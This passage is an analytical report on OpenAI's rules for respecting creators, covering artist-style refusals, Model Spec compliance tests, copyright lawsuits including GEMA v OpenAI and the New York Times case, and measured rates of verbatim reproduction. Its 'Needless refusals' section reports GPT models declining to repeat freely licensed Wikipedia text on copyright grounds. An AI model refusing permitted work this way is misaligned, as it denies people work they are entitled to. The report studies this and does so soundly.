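It is harder to tell what replaced them. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published on 21 April, describes checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes similar checks for the next model, which can change a picture's style while keeping more of its details. Neither card mentions artists' styles or copyright. OpenAI's published results for Images 2.5 cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and wrongdoing, plus a mixed category that includes religious figures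 and fabricated depictions of real people.

OpenAI may still refuse requests to imitate living artists' styles. It built the newer safeguards on those of earlier models, and a system card need not repeat every policy. But outsiders can't tell from these cards whether it still refuses them, or how often the refusals work.

### Should a tool refuse to imitate a living artist?

The main argument for refusing requests to imitate an artist's style is that it protects the artist's livelihood. A publisher who wants a cover in an illustrator's style has less reason to hire the illustrator if typing a name produces something close enough. People could always imitate a successful illustrator, but they needed skill and time, and usually charged for it. ITPro's *OpenAI takes on Midjourney with DALL-E 3 image generation enhanced by ChatGPT* reported that artists with a trademark style were particularly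 worried about models copying it on request.

Imitating a style can also harm an artist's reputation, which was part of Ortiz's complaint. The University of Sydney (2025) noted that the White House had published a Ghibli-style image of a crying woman being deported. The studio lost no commission, since nobody would have hired it to draw that picture, but the image attached a look that people associate with Ghibli to a political message the studio had not chosen.

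But artists also learn by imitating each other, and a style rarely belongs to one person. If the first painter to use broken brushstrokes and outdoor light could have stopped everyone else from using them, there would have been no Impressionist movement. Refusing a request because it names an artist also blocks uses that do the artist no harm, such as a student's comparison of two painters, a parody, or an illustrator's request for a rough draft in her own style. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, argues more broadly that companies undervalue small moments of delight when they weigh them against hypothetical worst cases. A stricter policy would have prevented the German cat owner's picture, for example.

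Imitating a style can also raise copyright questions. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer whom O'Brien and Parvini interviewed, agreed that style in general is not copyrightable, but said people often use the word for specific elements of a work. Someone could freeze a frame of *Spirited Away*, he said, and find substantially similar elements in an AI picture. He also asked whether OpenAI had a licence to train on the films, which the company did not answer.

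For living individual artists, the livelihood argument is strong enough to justify a refusal. Users lose fairly little, because they can still ask for a movement, a medium or a mood. The benefit is also limited, as the Kusama test shows, but the refusal at least stops people from using an artist's name to quickly get a replacement for that artist's work.

OpenAI's exception for studios is easier to defend on livelihood than on other grounds. The man with the cat would not have commissioned a portrait from Studio Ghibli, which makes its money from films. Concerns about reputation and copying weigh against the exception, because a studio has a valuable name and many protected characters and scenes that a model might reproduce. OpenAI did not make the livelihood argument. It said only that people had made delightful things, a reason that would apply equally to allowing the styles of living painters.

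The policy would be more consistent if OpenAI checked the finished picture as well as the name in the request. OpenAI already checks images for other violations before showing them, so it could also check whether they closely resemble a particular artist's works. It would then have to decide how close is too close, which it can avoid by using a list of names.

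## Do OpenAI's models follow the rule, and does it answer creators' complaints?

OpenAI has published scores for how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, but no separate score for the creators rule. Court filings suggest that ChatGPT rarely prints passages from protected books or news articles in ordinary use, although a German court found that it had given out large parts of well-known songs when users simply asked. Many creators object instead that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission. The rule can't resolve that complaint, because it covers only what a model gives to users.

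### OpenAI's compliance tests

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests covering the whole Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The set has 596 short conversations covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause of the Spec. OpenAI's researchers wrote the conversations with help from models such as GPT-5. Each conversation has a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance in that case.

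The model under test writes a reply. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and grades the reply from 1 to 7. It grades each reply five times, and the median is the score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant. According to OpenAI's instructions for running the tests, each model answered every prompt 20 times for the published results.

GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, o3 80 percent, GPT-5 Instant 82 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84 and 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe think most of the improvement is real, but some was to be expected because OpenAI had revised the Model Spec after training the older models.

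None of these figures measures compliance with the creators rule alone. OpenAI's software reports one score for each top-level section, and the rule is in "Stay in bounds", which also covers topics such as weapons and privacy. A model could do badly on prompts about lyrics and still score well on the section. Outsiders can run the prompts for a single rule, but the set averages fewer than three per focus area.

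The tests also cover only text, so they don't show how the models handle characters or artists' styles. They use simple everyday requests and leave out attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view" and advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The grader is itself an OpenAI model, so it might misread a rule in the same way as the model it is grading.

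Outside researchers had already tried something similar. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 prompts for each of 46 statements in the Model Spec and used language models as judges. When each company's model judged its own replies against that company's principles, OpenAI's scored 76 percent, Anthropic's 82 percent and Google's 64 percent. The judges sometimes read a statement too literally, marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the Model Spec called for generic advice and a disclaimer. The creators rule is only one sentence long, so a judge has much less wording to apply.

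In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that publishing a model spec benefits the public only if people can see whether models follow it. Otherwise, people may trust a model that doesn't follow its spec, and a company could respond to criticism by changing the document but not the model. He wants developers to report a result for every behaviour in the document or explain why they have none, publish figures from real use, and keep a record of serious violations.

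OpenAI's tests partly do this, but not for the creators rule. The most detailed public figures on how often ChatGPT reproduces protected text come from lawsuits against the company. Chan also concedes that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to write vaguer rules.

### How often ChatGPT reproduces protected text

Groups of authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI in a New York court. In November 2025 a magistrate judge there ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Experts on both sides have searched conversations for copied passages.

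In the authors' case, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert looked for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' side found 31 such passages in a larger sample of 108 million conversations. When the authors' expert tried to extract text, the longest continuous passage was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the book.

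The figures for news are similar. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the publishers' case reports 24 verbatim passages in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI's expert also asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 replies.

OpenAI has an interest in low numbers, but it says the plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates. This is good evidence that copying is rare across all conversations, but much weaker evidence that models refuse when someone asks for protected text. Most people use ChatGPT for things like emails and homework and never ask it for a chapter of a novel, so the overall rate could be tiny even if the model usually provided the text when asked. A better measure of compliance would count only the conversations in which someone asked for protected text.

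The low rate may also be due in large part to safeguards outside the model. OpenAI removes repeated passages from its training data, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times. It also trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, a filter checks the model's output against a list of passages that OpenAI's tests found especially likely to reappear. The filter can block a passage even when the model has broken the rule.

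Conversations from before OpenAI added the filter would be a better test of the models themselves. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from that period, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations have also asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. The newest models in these cases are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the figures may not hold for the models people use now.

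### Needless refusals

A model can also fail by refusing requests that don't harm creators. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gave models text from Wikipedia and asked them to repeat it. The GPT models occasionally declined and cited copyright policy, even though Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy its text with attribution.

The researchers came across these refusals while studying how models moderate social issues. Their finding shows that the mistake happens, but not how often models refuse old poems or songs in the public domain. OpenAI's training may contribute to the problem. In the authors' court case, OpenAI described its copyright training as "enormously successful" because models learned to refuse requests for copyrighted content. A model rewarded for refusing can easily learn to refuse too often.

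### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA said that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

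Klos (2025) reported in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that neither side disputed OpenAI's use of the lyrics in training. In its defence, OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns learned from the training data and don't store particular texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that the models contained the lyrics in a form users could extract, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also held that giving the lyrics to users was a further infringement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court decided Germany's exception for text and data mining,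 the automated analysis of large amounts of material, didn't apply.

The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, was responsible for the models' design and operated them, while the prompts were simple. This reasoning would be harder to apply if a user had worked hard to get round a refusal.

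The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. It dismissed the claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights.

The judgment isn't final. OpenAI announced an appeal, according to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice could clarify some of the same legal questions.

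The Munich court took the same view of memorisation in GEMA's later case against Suno, a music generator. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains a copy. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model.

OpenAI's own lyrics example covers the outputs in the GEMA case almost exactly, so a model that followed it would not have produced them. The ruling on memorisation is a bigger problem for OpenAI, because declining to print the lyrics doesn't remove them from the model. If the ruling stands, a model that never output a line of "Atemlos" could still infringe, though without outputs GEMA would find it much harder to prove that the model contained the lyrics.

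### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of trying to "free-ride" on its journalism. Its complaint included several near-verbatim excerpts from Times articles that the companies' chatbots had produced. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these "highly anomalous results", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

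OpenAI argues quite persuasively that readers don't use ChatGPT as a free copy of the newspaper, and the later figures support this. The excerpts still show that the models had memorised some articles. A New York court could also view the excerpts differently from the Munich court, which relied on simple prompts.

The case now includes four other groups of news plaintiffs and more than 10.8 million articles. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The publishers did not seek a ruling on OpenAI's outputs because they want the court to decide on sanctions first, so the court could rule on training before it rules on outputs that copy articles. The court had not yet ruled on fair use as of 2 November, according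 to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The publishers also object to ChatGPT's web browsing, which fetches current pages to answer a question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that it argued training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT limits how many words from a single source can appear in an answer based on browsing. The October 2025 Model Spec doesn't mention this limit.

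### Training without permission

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, asked the same court in September 2026 to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed authors' rights by pirating their books and copying them to train AI. The alleged infringement took place before any user typed a prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a website that distributes books without permission, but says it did not use material downloaded from the site for the later models in the case.

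OpenAI argues that training is fair use. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage and adjusts its internal numbers when it is wrong. OpenAI says the purpose is to teach the model general patterns of language and facts about the world, whereas authors write for people to read. It also argues that ChatGPT doesn't replace the books used in training, since it almost never shows users their text.

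OpenAI has some legal support. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against Meta and Anthropic that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026, the US Justice Department backed OpenAI, writing that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). The department also urged courts to consider training separately from outputs (Lowenstein Sandler, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*).

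The California rulings help OpenAI, but they don't decide the New York cases. The Times disputes that training is transformative, and it says the California plaintiffs hadn't shown that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The judge in the Meta case called the evidence before him thin, and the publishers now cite his suggestion that a flood of AI-written articles could harm the market for news. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors.

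OpenAI also uses its models' refusals to defend its training. It told the court that its models "are trained to refuse" requests for old articles and therefore don't compete with the originals. A songwriter could fairly object that a rule about respecting creators helps OpenAI use their work without paying, though the songwriter also gains when ChatGPT declines to print a song.

OpenAI also responds to complaints by pointing to deals and opt-outs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists partnerships with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and says that more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic and Vox Media, had joined by the end of 2024. These deals mainly concern news and magazine publishers, and do little for a novelist or lyricist. OpenAI hasn't conceded that it needs permission, and in the authors' case it argues that the law doesn't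 recognise lost licence fees for training as a harm.

Website owners can block OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, through a file called robots.txt. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and browsing, so a publisher can allow one and refuse the other. By the end of 2023, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. Blocking helps a newspaper, but it doesn't remove articles from a model OpenAI has already trained. It does almost nothing for an author whose novel is on a pirate site, because the author doesn't control the site.

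In another dispute, over credit, the news site Raw Story accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from its articles while preparing training data. A judge dismissed the case in November 2024, but an appeals court revived it on 4 December 2026, as Raw Story (2026) reported. In the Times case, where publishers make a similar claim, OpenAI says it was extracting readable text from web pages and did not intend to remove authors' names or copyright notices.

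### Which complaints could the rule address?

The table assumes that every model follows the October 2025 rule perfectly.

| Complaint | What the rule would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prints a whole song or article | The model would decline | Uncertainty about short quotations |
| The model has memorised a work | Users would be less likely to see the text | The memorised text itself |
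| OpenAI trained on work without permission or payment | Nothing | The whole complaint |
| OpenAI removed names and notices from training data | Nothing, though "respect" might mean crediting authors in answers | The missing information |
| AI-written books and articles compete with human work | Nothing, unless they copy protected text | Most of the complaint |
| A summary replaces a visit to a news site | Very little | Most of the complaint |

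The rule could worsen the problem behind the last complaint. OpenAI's approved answer to the paywall request offers facts instead of the article, and publishers fear that readers who get the facts from ChatGPT will not visit their sites.

The rule would be more useful against some of the tools developers have built on OpenAI's platform. The publishers name several in their brief, including "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". A model that followed the rule would refuse to print a protected article even inside a tool built for that purpose.
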